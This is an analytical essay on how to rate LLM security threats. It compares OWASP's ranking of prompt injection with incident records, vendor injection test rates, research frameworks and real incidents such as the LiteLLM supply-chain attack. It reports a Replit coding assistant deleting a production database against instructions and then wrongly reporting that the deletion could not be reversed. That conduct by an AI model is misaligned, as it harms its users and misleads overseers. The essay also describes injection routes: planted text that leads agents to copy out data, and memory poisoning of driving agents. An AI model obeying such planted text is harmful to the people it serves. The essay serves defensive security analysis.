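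OWASP may have averaged scores instead, which would preserve the size of a lead. For example, if injection scored 100 with voters and 5 in the record, its total would be about 76. Disclosure, with 60 from voters and 90 in the record, would total 67.5 and stay second. Or the project leads may have relied partly on judgement. ReversingLabs reports their view that the record's 25% weight can shift an entry "by a tier" when the gap is wide, and Invicti gives the argument about defences as the main reason injection stayed on top. The published order doesn't show which method they used or how close injection came to losing first place.

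### Risk before and after defences

Injection's first place is easier to interpret if risk before defences is separated from the risk that remains after them. The first is the harm a threat would do if nobody tried to stop it, and the second is the harm it does anyway. The two can give opposite rankings, as in these invented figures for one year:

| | Injection | False output |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events if nobody had defences | 20,000 | 2,000 |
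| Harmful events with today's defences | 100 | 1,500 |
| Events that reach a public database | 10 | 300 |

Here, without defences, injection would be ten times as common as harmful false output. With defences, false output is 15 times as common as injection, and 30 times as common in the public record.

An incident record can supply only the last row, an incomplete count of what gets past the defences. It is less clear what the vote measures. Patel says it reflects what practitioners worry about and focus on. One voter might consider what would happen without any filters, and another what still goes wrong with them. OWASP defends the result as a rating of what would happen without filters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's report as saying that the public count "understates the risk that mature teams already spend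 real money holding off".

A team starting a new product needs to know the risk before defences, while a team whose product already has filters and restricted permissions needs to know the risk that remains. The weighted average of the vote and the record estimates neither of these. The two sources seem to measure different quantities, so the 75/25 split is closer to a policy on whom to trust. If they were noisy measurements of the same quantity, averaging them would cancel some of the noise, and the more reliable source would deserve more weight.

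A count of incidents also ignores how bad each one was. In the earlier example of the mail assistant, a missed deadline cost $2,000 and a contract leak $400,000. Five leaks would cost $2 million and 500 missed deadlines $1 million, but a count would rank the deadlines far higher. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a commentary by a security vendor, concludes from the incident record that the most expensive failures have no attacker. The number of incidents cannot support that claim. It would need a measure of the harm each incident did, such as the severity ratings that MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes.

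### Do good defences explain the low count?

OWASP calls its explanation a "defense effect". It relies on five premises, some of them unstated:

1. Injection would often succeed if nobody tried to stop it.
2. Companies work hard to stop it.
3. Their defences prevent most of the damage.
4. Less damage means fewer public records.
5. Defences reduce the count for injection much more than the counts for other threats.

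The first two are plausible. Language models do not reliably separate instructions from data, and injection is the best-known attack on them.

The third explanation, that defences keep the incident count low, fits awkwardly with OWASP's advice to assume that the model will be fooled. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, detection is probably not keeping the count low. Restricting what a model can do could still limit the damage, as with the summary-only mail assistant, but the rise of excessive agency to third place suggests that many companies have not done this. Invicti also says that injections hidden in images, audio or video mostly face no defences, so defences can't explain why the record contains few of them.

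The fourth premise holds better for harms than for flaws. A flaw in a product can receive a CVE, as EchoLeak did, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Spending on security can even increase the number of recorded flaws, because some of the money pays researchers to look for them.

The fifth premise is the weakest. Companies have spent decades protecting confidential data, yet disclosure ranks high in both the incident record and the expert vote. Defences could keep injection out of the top ten while disclosure stays near the top only if they were far more effective, or far more widespread, than defences against leaks, which would be surprising because injection has no patch.

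A simpler explanation may be that few criminals bother with injection because stolen passwords and ordinary software flaws still work well for them, which would keep the count low even if defences were poor. Invicti says the low count reflects defensive spending rather than a shrinking risk, but a count of successful attacks can't distinguish attacks that failed from attacks that nobody attempted. Without data on attempts, Invicti's argument is also hard to refute, because Invicti could read a high count as evidence that injection is dangerous and a low one as evidence that defences are working.

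### Injections filed under their consequences

Incident records may list some injections under other names. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes an OWASP diagram that arranges the ten entries in three rings. Injection, supply chain and poisoning are in the outer ring, as ways into a system. Excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses and output handling are in the middle ring, where they pass the attack on and make it worse. Disclosure, unbounded consumption and misinformation are in the centre, as the resulting damage. Eric's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (2026) adds that OWASP draws the middle four with dashed outlines because they can belong to more than one ring.

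A single attack can therefore match several entries. NTTデータ先端技術 quotes an example from OWASP's entry on injection, in which an attacker plants text in a support ticket or an issue tracker. A user's model reads the text and uses the user's credentials to copy out a database, which the attacker could not have done directly. A classifier could reasonably label this as injection, excessive agency or disclosure. If it has to choose one label and goes by the result, the attack is recorded as disclosure and is not counted as injection.

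The known results fit this explanation fairly well. Disclosure and misinformation, which OWASP treats as types of damage, ranked high in the record, while injection, a way in, ranked low. But misfiled attacks would not account for misinformation's high rank, because most false output involves no injection. The positions of supply chain and poisoning in the record would be a useful check, since both should also have ranked lower than their true frequency would justify if the classifiers favoured consequences over causes.

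Another OWASP publication gives some reason to doubt that defences alone explain the difference. *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (Help Net Security, 2026) covers OWASP's June report on the security of AI agents, which draws on CVEs, vendor advisories and breach reports. Injection can hardly be behind most failures in one collection and outside the top ten in another unless the collections cover different systems or classify cases differently. Both may be true here. The June report covers only agents, where an injection can do more harm, and a report about what "drives" failures presumably looks for causes.

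### Flaws that never get a public identifier

Vulnerability databases also miss some flaws. A company that runs an AI product on its own servers can fix a flaw without customers installing anything, so it may see little reason to request a CVE. Anthropic and GitHub assigned no CVEs for the coding-tool injections described earlier.

The gap is only partial, since Microsoft published a CVE for EchoLeak even though Copilot is a hosted service. Missing CVEs could explain why injection has fewer records than supply chain flaws, many of which are in software that customers download and have to update themselves. They are less useful for explaining why injection has fewer records than disclosure, because a hosted chatbot that leaks one customer's data to another through an ordinary programming error may also be missing from the databases for the same reason.

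### Visible mistakes are easier to report

Databases of harm depend on what people notice and report. MIT warns that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, has some sampling bias because it relies on voluntary submissions, and that its reports vary in quality and detail. When a lawyer's filing cites a court case that an AI invented, the judge, the opposing side and any journalist who reads the filing can discover the error. But the victim of a prompt injection that copies a mailbox may never notice it, and a company that does discover one has good reasons not to disclose it.

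This bias could raise misinformation and lower injection at the same time, which neither the argument about defences nor the one about missing CVEs can do. It also means that the ranking depends on how many records OWASP took from each kind of database. A false answer is not normally a flaw that gets a CVE, so nearly all the misinformation records presumably came from the database of harms. Suppose 40% of harm reports concern misinformation and 20% of vulnerability records concern the supply chain, with neither threat appearing in the other database:

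| Harm reports | Vulnerability records | Misinformation | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 800 | 800 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 600 |

The order reverses between the first row and the last, although neither threat has become more common.

The ranking also depends on what counts as an incident. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset compiled by the developer emmanuelgjr, includes real breaches, disclosed flaws and attacks that researchers have only demonstrated. It also has one entry for each probe in garak, an automated tool for testing language models. According to its announcement, the dataset has 7,725 entries, about as many as OWASP collected. Counting demonstrations would favour threats that researchers like to study, and injection is one of the most popular. The dataset leaves out bias and unfairness unless they involve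 a security problem such as stolen data, so it would probably rank threats differently from a collection built on press reports.

### What would tell the explanations apart

These explanations may all be partly true. They predict different things, so better data could show how much each contributes.

| Explanation for injection's low count | Useful data | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
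| Defences stop it | Attempts and successes, with the defences in place | Many attempts, with successes mostly in poorly defended systems |
| Few attackers try it | Attempts against decoy assistants open to the public | Few attempts, even against easy targets |
| Records list the consequence | A sample labelled separately for cause and result | Many leaks and harmful actions that began with an injection |
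| Hosted flaws get no CVE | Vendors' private bounty reports, matched with CVEs | A smaller share of injection flaws with a CVE than of other flaws |
| Reports favour visible errors | Separate rankings for each database, and audits of randomly chosen companies | Many injections in the audits that no database contains |

Relabelling the incidents would be the easiest place to start, because OWASP already has the records. Reviewers could take a random sample of 400 and note how each incident began and what damage it did. If about 10% began with an injection, the margin of error on that share would be about three percentage points at 95% confidence. The dataset from emmanuelgjr already has separate fields for the attack route and the impact, and allows several OWASP categories for each entry. Relabelling can't recover incidents that nobody reported, but it would show whether injection is absent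 from the recorded incidents or just filed under other categories.

Publishing a separate ranking for each database would be just as easy and would show how far misinformation's position depends on the mix.

The argument about defences would be harder to test, because public reports seldom mention failed attacks. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* provides some of the missing information by recording what started each incident, what the agent could reach, which safeguard was present and whether it held. If most recorded injections got past strong safeguards, OWASP's explanation would look doubtful. But an incident registry will still contain few attacks that a safeguard stopped completely, so companies would also have to share their logs of blocked attempts.

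The vote would be easier to interpret if OWASP asked voters separately how much harm each threat would do in an unprotected product and how much it still does in the products they work on. If injection ranked first for harm in unprotected products but much lower for harm in the voters' own products, the vote and the incident record would largely agree. If it ranked first on both, either the voters would be overestimating how much gets past defenses, or the incident databases would be missing many attacks.

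## What can published research on attacks say about severity?

Incident databases miss attacks that nobody notices or reports. Researchers who attack a system themselves avoid that problem because they know how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. Their experiments can show whether an attack is possible, how often it works in a given test, and what an attacker could reach with it. Only the last of these concerns severity, and it depends on the system the researchers tested.

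### A success rate is not a severity rating

Suppose a paper reports that hidden text in an email made a mail assistant look up its owner's contracts in 30 of 100 attempts. One success proves that the attack is possible, and the 30% rate helps a firm estimate its likelihood, but the severity depends on whether the assistant can send the contracts to an outsider. A more robust model might cut the rate from 30% to 3%, but each successful theft would be just as bad.

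Some research shows only that an attack is possible. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes injected text that made OpenAI's agents pursue an attacker's goal while copying the text into email replies, files and Slack posts. OpenAI's testers found this in simulated environments. The finding gives firms a good reason to check whether their agents read one another's output, but it doesn't show how often such attacks happen, and the damage would depend on what those agents can access.

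Even the word "success" covers very different events. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 22 studies that attacked AI agents and released code, prompts or data. They found that an attack success rate may count prohibited text, the choice of a malicious tool, a leak, or a change to an outside system. They recommend separating three levels:

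- **Model compromise:** the attack changes the model's response.
- **Agent compromise:** it changes the agent's goal, plan or chosen action.
- **System impact:** it produces a harmful or unauthorised change that somebody can verify.

In one of the studies, attackers intercepted messages between agents and made the agents change their answers to a multiple-choice exam. Another, AgentDojo, checks whether an agent has carried out the attacker's task in a simulated mailbox or bank. A 40% success rate would be much more worrying in AgentDojo than in the exam. But an attack on a simulated bank does no real harm, so a firm still has to work out how much harm the same action would do in its own product.

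### Injection rates in system cards

AI companies publish the results of their own injection tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) reports figures from its June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5, *System Card* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers an August update from OpenAI. Cross gives an October figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, taken from a blog's analysis of the card.

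| Model | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, up to 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 3.7%, or 0% with safeguards |
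| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's injection test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by an automated attacker | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 2.87% |

How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test, but attackers with 200 attempts usually succeeded when it was operating a graphical interface. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 75 times as often against indirect attacks as against direct ones, and the indirect rate is the relevant one for a mail assistant. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages describe its test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

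The safeguards around a model matter too. Opus 5 reached 0% in the browser only with Auto Mode, which scans incoming data for hidden instructions before the model processes it and blocks dangerous actions. Without Auto Mode, Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5, at 0.93% against 3.7%, so a firm that uses Opus 5 without it can't rely on the 0%.

Even with Auto Mode, 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a small failure rate. If they were a random sample of the attacks the product will face, the true success rate of those attacks could still be as high as 2.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). They are not a random sample, because real attackers will look for whatever the test left out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

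The result also depends on who is attacking. OpenAI trained an AI system called GPT-Red to find injections, and compared it with human testers on indirect attacks against GPT-5.1, an older model. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. The human results alone would have made the model look far safer than it was. Tests with adaptive attackers, who change their approach after a failure, are therefore more informative than tests with a fixed list of attacks, but they still show only what those attackers could do.

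Gray Swan is an outside security firm, so its benchmark is the closest of these to an independent test. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 5.5% of cases, Fable 5 in 2.8%, Mythos 5 in 2.6% and Opus 5 in 2.0%. Anthropic treats Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as equivalent in its agent safety tests, so the 0.2-point gap between them is probably mostly noise. Opus 5's 0.6-point lead over Mythos 5 is only three times as large. These figures date from July and are for older models. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on the external benchmark, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed in November.

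### Low rates and repeated attempts

As in the earlier example of ten messages, a low rate per attempt is not very reassuring when attempts are cheap. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. At 0.05%, the rate for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be 39%.

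However, attempts are seldom independent. A published rate is usually an average over many scenarios, some of which may be easy to attack and others nearly impossible. Repeating an attack on a target that always resists it achieves nothing. The attacker may also learn from each failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Here are four invented cases, all with a 1% success rate on the first attempt:

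| How the attack behaves | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every target gives way 1% of the time | 63% |
| Half the targets give way 2% of the time, the rest never | 43% |
| One target in 100 always gives way, the rest never | 1% |
| The rate rises steadily from 1% to 2% as the attacker learns | 78% |

The simple formula can be far off, as the results for Opus 4.6 show. If attempts were independent, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would give an attacker a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Anthropic's attackers needed 200 attempts to reach about the same level. Some scenarios were probably easy and others very hard, so most of the extra attempts went into the hard ones. Applying the formula to an average rate will therefore often overstate the danger from a persistent attacker, unless that attacker learns quickly.

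Defenders can also make later attempts depend on earlier ones. A firm that notices the first few failed attempts can block the sender, which leaves the attacker with fewer than 100 tries. If the attacker puts hostile text in a web page instead, the firm won't notice the failures unless someone logs what the model reads.

The outcomes of attempts on different users of the same product are linked too. Suppose an attacker sends one message to 1,000 people with the same mail assistant, and the average success rate is 1%. The expected number of leaks is ten, and if the outcomes are independent, the actual number will nearly always be close to that. If the message works on either everybody or nobody, there is a 1% chance of 1,000 leaks at once. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but a firm that could survive ten leaks might not survive 1,000.

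What the percentage counts also matters. If the 0.41% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a share of attempts, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, it already accounts for the repeated attempts. Anthropic's browser figure for Opus 5 presumably counts attempts, since 3.7% of 129 scenarios is about 4.8, which isn't a whole number.

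### Turning the literature into ratings

Some researchers rate threats without running tests of this kind. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Narajala and Narayan (2025) present ATFAA, a framework that rates each of nine threats to AI agents on its likelihood, its impact and how hard it is to detect.

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking the agent's reasoning | High | Critical | An agent approves transactions that break compliance rules |
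| Corrupting its goals | Medium | Critical | A security agent learns to value speed over checking |
| Poisoning its memory or knowledge | High | Severe | False security exceptions mislead an agent about unauthorised access |
| Making it take unauthorised actions | High | Critical | An attacker chains two tools to steal data |
| Exhausting its computing resources | High | Medium | None |
| Impersonating a user or agent | High | Critical | None |
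| Exploiting people's trust in the agent | Very High | Severe | None |
| Flooding human reviewers | High | Severe | None |
| Evading logs and detection | Medium | Severe | None |

These ratings are hard to trace to evidence. Narajala and Narayan define likelihood as the "probability or ease" of a threat, and a High rating means the attack exploits common weaknesses and needs little access or knowledge. But an easy attack can still be rare if attackers gain little from it. They rate no threat's likelihood as Low, and they rate one as Very High, a level that isn't on the framework's scale. The worked examples describe what an attacker could do but give no measured rates.

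Seven security researchers and AI practitioners reviewed a preliminary version of the framework and commented on its categories, the technical feasibility of the attacks and their relevance to real deployments. Their review supports including the nine threats, but it is weak evidence for rating one High and another Medium. Narajala and Narayan acknowledge that the framework is mainly theoretical and call for tests on live systems. Their ratings are best treated as hypotheses until those tests are done.

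Eslami and Yu (2025), in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, use more numbers. They take 15 threats from an OWASP list and rate each one for cars in which AI agents interpret the driver's wishes and propose driving strategies. Each threat gets four ratings, for its effect on safety, how hard it is to detect, how long it persists, and how far it distorts the system's goals. Low counts as 1, Medium as 2, High as 3 and Critical as 4. The total sets the severity band:

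- 4 to 7: Low
- 8 to 10: Medium
- 11 to 13: High
- 14 to 16: Critical

Eslami and Yu repeat this rating for six kinds of car, which differ in whether a person drives and how capable the agents are. Memory poisoning scores a total of 4 in a manually driven car with simple agents and 15 in an autonomous car with highly capable ones. A strength of the method is that the rating depends on the system.

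Adding the ratings together is less convincing. Adding ranks is questionable anyway, as with AIVSS, and here the total can also hide the safety rating, which matters most in a car. A threat with a Critical effect on safety and Low ratings for everything else would total 7, which is Low. An attack that could crash the car would get that rating if it were easy to detect, short-lived and left the system's goals alone. A threat with a Low effect on safety and Critical ratings for the other three would total 13, which is High.

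Eslami and Yu rate 15 threats for six kinds of car on four dimensions, which makes 360 ratings, and they give no separate evidence for each. They also report two small experiments with the language model Llama 3.1. In the first, they planted a false note in an agent's memory suggesting that the car should not exceed about 45 km/h. Across eight driving scenarios, the target speeds fell from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h. In the second, false information from roadside infrastructure cut the target speed from about 90 km/h to 36 km/h in one scenario, and from 45 km/h to 9 km/h in a residential area.

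These experiments show that false text can change what the agents propose, but not that memory poisoning deserves its Critical safety rating for an autonomous car with highly capable agents. All the altered speeds stayed within the limits of the car's safety checks. Driving at 36 km/h on a fast road could be dangerous, but Eslami and Yu measured target speeds, not collisions. A simulation would need traffic behind the car to support the Critical rating.

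### Twenty-two scenarios in one research assistant

Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera, took a more empirical approach in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*. They attacked NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches documents and the web, drafts and refines a summary, and produces a report. In eight scenarios the user was the attacker, for example by asking for help making methamphetamine. In the other 14, hostile text arrived in the search results. They ran 21 attacks per scenario, five times each, or 2,310 runs in total.

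The team inserted the hostile text directly into the search results rather than relying on the assistant to retrieve a poisoned document. This let them test each step separately, and they scored the attack from 0 to 1 at three points. The scores therefore apply only once hostile text has reached the model. To estimate likelihood, a firm would have to multiply them by the chance that somebody plants such a document and the assistant retrieves it.

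Attacks through search results weakened between the first summary and the final report, with the mean score falling from 0.38 to 0.17. Attacks by the user did not weaken; their mean score went from 0.42 to 0.44. The later steps apparently discarded much of the irrelevant outside material but still treated the user's request as the task. A developer could therefore put extra checks on the user's request instead of adding another round of refinement.

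Attacks succeeded at least once in 19 of the 22 scenarios, partly because of how the attacks were selected. Human testers first wrote attacks for each scenario to make sure that its goal was attainable, and Lakera's automated attacker then produced variants. The remaining scenarios were ones where experts already expected to succeed. Selecting scenarios this way makes sense for finding weaknesses, but 19 out of 22 is not an estimate of the share of threats in general that would work.

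Ghosh and colleagues also added instructions telling the assistant not to include unrelated links or phrases. In the four scenarios they retested, the average score fell by about half, but the attack still succeeded at least once in each. They did not measure whether the new instructions made the reports less useful.

The scores have some measurement error. A language model graded many of the outputs. In a sample of 99, its grade matched a human's exactly in 76.8% of cases and was within half a point in 98%. The model's mean grade was 0.27 and the humans' was 0.30, so the model slightly understated the attacks' success. Because partial successes earn half a point, a score of 0.17 could come from 17 complete successes in 100 runs or from 34 partial ones, so it can't be read as a 17% success rate.

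Ghosh and colleagues call these numbers risk scores and define risk as a combination of likelihood and severity, but the scores don't account for severity. In one scenario, the attack succeeds if the words "SYSTEM COMPROMISED" appear in a medical report. In another, it succeeds if the report falsely claims that cystic fibrosis treatments don't work for Hispanic and African American patients. Both successes count as 1, but only the second could lead a doctor to withhold treatment.

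The study by Ghosh and colleagues gives much better evidence than ATFAA about how often certain attacks work, but it covers only one assistant. That assistant's search tools are read-only, so the study could not test attacks in which an agent sends money or deletes files. ATFAA covers more kinds of harm but includes almost no measurements. A team rating its own agent could choose scenarios from ATFAA's list, test them as Ghosh and colleagues did, and then rate the harm of each successful attack separately.

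### Which threats researchers have measured

Researchers have studied some threats far more than others. Baek and colleagues found that their 22 studies concentrated on attacks through prompts, memory and tools. Sixteen tested only single agents. The researchers also examined 11 benchmarks, some of them very large:

| Threat | Examples of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Indirect injection through tools | InjecAgent, with 1,054 cases, and AgentDojo, with 629 |
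| Policy violations and injection in leading models | 1.8 million attacks on 22 models |
| Malicious tool descriptions | MCPTox, with 1,348 cases built on 45 live servers |
| Attacks over long tasks, including memory poisoning | AgentLAB, with 644 cases |
| Intercepted messages between agents | One of the 22 studies |
| Private data leaking from one agent's memory to another | One of the 22 studies |
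| Flooding human reviewers | None of the 22 studies |

The review included only studies that released code, data or similar material, so Baek and colleagues warn that its gaps may not be gaps in the whole field. In ATFAA, Narajala and Narayan rate the likelihood of flooding human reviewers as High and of exploiting people's trust in an agent as Very High, but none of the 22 studies lists either among the attacks it demonstrated. The ratings could be right, since people tire of approving requests and trust confident answers, but the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as studies of how people respond to alarms.

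Results are also hard to generalise when only one study has examined a threat. Agents arranged in a chain, where each passes its work to the next, were particularly vulnerable in the study of intercepted messages, but chains were among the arrangements that leaked least in the study of memory leaks. These findings don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different attackers and measured different harms. But a designer who had read only one of them might draw the wrong conclusion about whether chains are safe.

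Researchers test defences less often than attacks. Only seven of the 22 studies evaluated a defence, and Baek and colleagues found few tests in which the attacker adapted to the defence. A defence can look strong against a fixed list of attacks only because nobody has tried to get around it. Ghosh and colleagues likewise treat the result on such a list as an upper limit on a system's security.

### Why published attacks tend to succeed

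Published research tends to overrepresent successful attacks. Breaking a well-known product makes an obvious paper, but a researcher who fails after a month may have nothing to publish. Failure is also harder to interpret, because a better attacker might have succeeded. No one seems to have measured this bias well for attacks on AI agents, but even a moderate bias could distort the published success rates.

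For example, suppose ten teams each try the same attack on a different product, with success rates of 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. The average is about 16%. If only the three teams with rates of 20% or more publish, the published average is about 47%. A reader who rated the attack from those papers would think it nearly three times as reliable as it is, and would not learn that it always failed on two of the products.

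The bias in published research affects estimates of likelihood more than estimates of severity. One genuine demonstration that an attack can make an agent forward a mailbox shows that the harm is possible in that system, even if many other teams failed elsewhere. But the bias can also affect severity ratings for a whole class of threats, because researchers have reason to choose targets with powerful tools and valuable data. An analyst who rates prompt injection by the worst published cases will overrate it for a product that only writes summaries.

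AI companies have the opposite incentive when they test their own models, since a low rate helps sell the product. They choose the scenarios, the attackers and the number of attempts. Anthropic did publish the unflattering 78.6% for Opus 4.6, so companies don't always hide bad results. A high rate in an attack paper and a low rate in a system card may both be accurate, because the researchers and the company each chose their own test.

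Publishing failed attempts would reduce the bias. Ghosh and colleagues released records of 10,796 runs of the research assistant, including many in which the attack failed and some with no attack. Other researchers can use those records to calculate their own rates and to regrade the successful attacks by how much harm each would have done.

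## What do real attacks and disclosed flaws add?

Laboratory tests cover only the attacks that researchers choose to try. A security team needs evidence from products in use to learn what attackers attempt in practice and how much they harm their victims. The table lists this evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can establish about severity | What it can establish about likelihood |
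|---|---|---|
| Confirmed attack with a victim | How much damage the attack did in at least one system | That the threat is real, though not how common it is |
| Attempt seen in the wild | What the attacker wanted | That somebody is trying, though not that it works |
| Flaw disclosed by researchers | What an attacker could have done in that product | That the route was open until the vendor closed it |
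| Red-team finding | What skilled testers could reach in that product | Very little, because the testers chose the target |

The order ranks evidence by how close it comes to real harm, so it doesn't hold for every purpose. A disclosed flaw can be more useful than a real attack for rating severity, because researchers usually describe exactly what an attacker could have taken, while a breached company may say almost nothing about what it lost.

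### OWASP's evidence on agents

The June report on AI agents mentioned earlier is OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. The previous year's edition listed plausible threats, while this one has documented cases for nearly every category of risk. According to Help Net Security, OWASP tracks 53 agent projects, 28 of them coding agents. The workflow automation platform n8n has the most security advisories, with 57. Claude Code has 22, AutoGPT 15, Dify 13 and Roo-Code 11.

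An advisory is a public notice about a flaw, so these counts depend on how many people look for flaws and how willing the project is to publish them. Suppose two tools each contain 40 flaws. Researchers find 20 in the popular tool, and its maintainers publish an advisory for each. They find five in the obscure tool, and its owner publishes one advisory. The counts are 20 and 1, although the tools are equally flawed and the second has more unfixed flaws. Even companies with many advisories don't publish everything. Anthropic, for example, published no advisory for the $100 report described earlier.

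Coding agents make up 53% of the projects OWASP tracks, so they would account for about half the evidence even if attackers had no preference for them. They may well be more dangerous than other agents, since they run commands on developers' machines, but we can't tell that from the counts without some measure of how much each kind of agent is used.

Help Net Security also reports that prompt injection drives most agent failures. It cites OWASP, which links injection to six of the ten categories in its list of agent risks, but those six could contain nearly all the incidents or only a few. Some of the best-documented attacks in the article needed no injection. For example, an agent tool called postmark-mcp had 15 clean versions before a new one added a line that secretly sent data out.

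Individual cases in the collection are more informative than the totals. One flaw let an attacker tamper with the working environment of the coding tool Cursor so that harmless-looking commands on its approved list ran malicious code. Cursor approved those commands automatically, which made the attack easier. An assessor using AIVSS might have taken 17% off the score because Cursor had such a list. In 2025, a Replit coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing, then wrongly reported that the deletion could not be reversed. There was no attacker, but OWASP points out that an injection could have exploited the same permissions. The accident is therefore decent evidence of how severe an injection in that product could be, though not of how likely one is.

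### LiteLLM: a confirmed attack with an uncertain toll

LiteLLM is a software library that connects applications to AI services. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two altered versions on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they contained code that searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to an outside server. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack to a wider campaign that began five days earlier with the compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM ran Trivy while building its software, and *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff, says the compromised scanner could read the credentials used to publish new releases.

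Accounts differ on how long the altered versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with over 119,000 downloads. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites a count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The two download counts work out to roughly 780 and 1,020 a minute, so they differ mainly because the reported windows differ in length. Neither count measures the number of victims, because a company's automated builds can download the same package hundreds of times, and some machines may have held no secrets to steal.

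Hartman's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) identifies Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to AI companies, as the first confirmed victim. Mercor said it was one of thousands of firms affected, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Fortune (2026) described reports of leaked customer datasets as unconfirmed. The Next Web (2026) puts the exposed data at about four terabytes, possibly including the Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people, but attributes these details to court filings and the hackers' claims. The breach and the damaged business relationship are well supported, but the reported size of the theft rests partly on claims by people with a reason to exaggerate.

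Before the attack, a firm that ran LiteLLM next to its cloud credentials could reasonably have rated a malicious release as Critical in severity but very unlikely on any given day. OWASP's example of a compromised library already had a CVSS score of 9.3. The attack gave the firm little reason to change the severity rating, but it did give a reason to raise the likelihood. Above all, it showed how much exposure depended on one setting.

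Pinning a package means fixing the exact version to install. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and fetched the newest version. Willison reports that 88% of 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM had not pinned it tightly enough to exclude the altered versions. Customers using LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the image pins its components.

For a firm that did not pin, the risk depended on how often it installed. With one unpinned installation at a random time that day, its chance of hitting the window would have been:

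- 40 minutes: 40 ÷ 1,440 = 2.8%
- 2 hours 32 minutes: 152 ÷ 1,440 = 10.6%

A firm that installed every hour would have had a 67% chance of installing the malware with the shorter window and would certainly have installed it with the longer one. A firm that waited three days before accepting any new version, an approach PyPI recommends, would not have installed the malware, because PyPI had removed it by then. Waiting also delays urgent fixes, so PyPI suggests combining it with a scanner that lets security updates through.

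The LiteLLM case is weak evidence about AI-specific threats. Help Net Security describes the payload as an autonomous attack bot, but PyPI and LiteLLM, which were closer to the event, both describe malware that harvested credentials. A conventional thief can do a lot of damage to AI companies by attacking ordinary software that the companies share. The incident belongs in a different category from prompt injection, so it doesn't support a higher rating for that threat.

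### Amazon Q: an attack that failed at the last step

In July 2025, an attacker added code to Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* says the extension had nearly one million installations and describes the added code as data-wiping. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says the attacker obtained an access token with excessive permissions and used it to add the code to the extension's public repository. Amazon's release process then included the code in version 1.84.0.

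The code contained a syntax error and could not carry out its task. AWS says the code changed no services or customer environments, so there is little established harm to customers beyond the trouble of updating. According to TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*, the attacker reportedly meant the code as a warning about Amazon's security.

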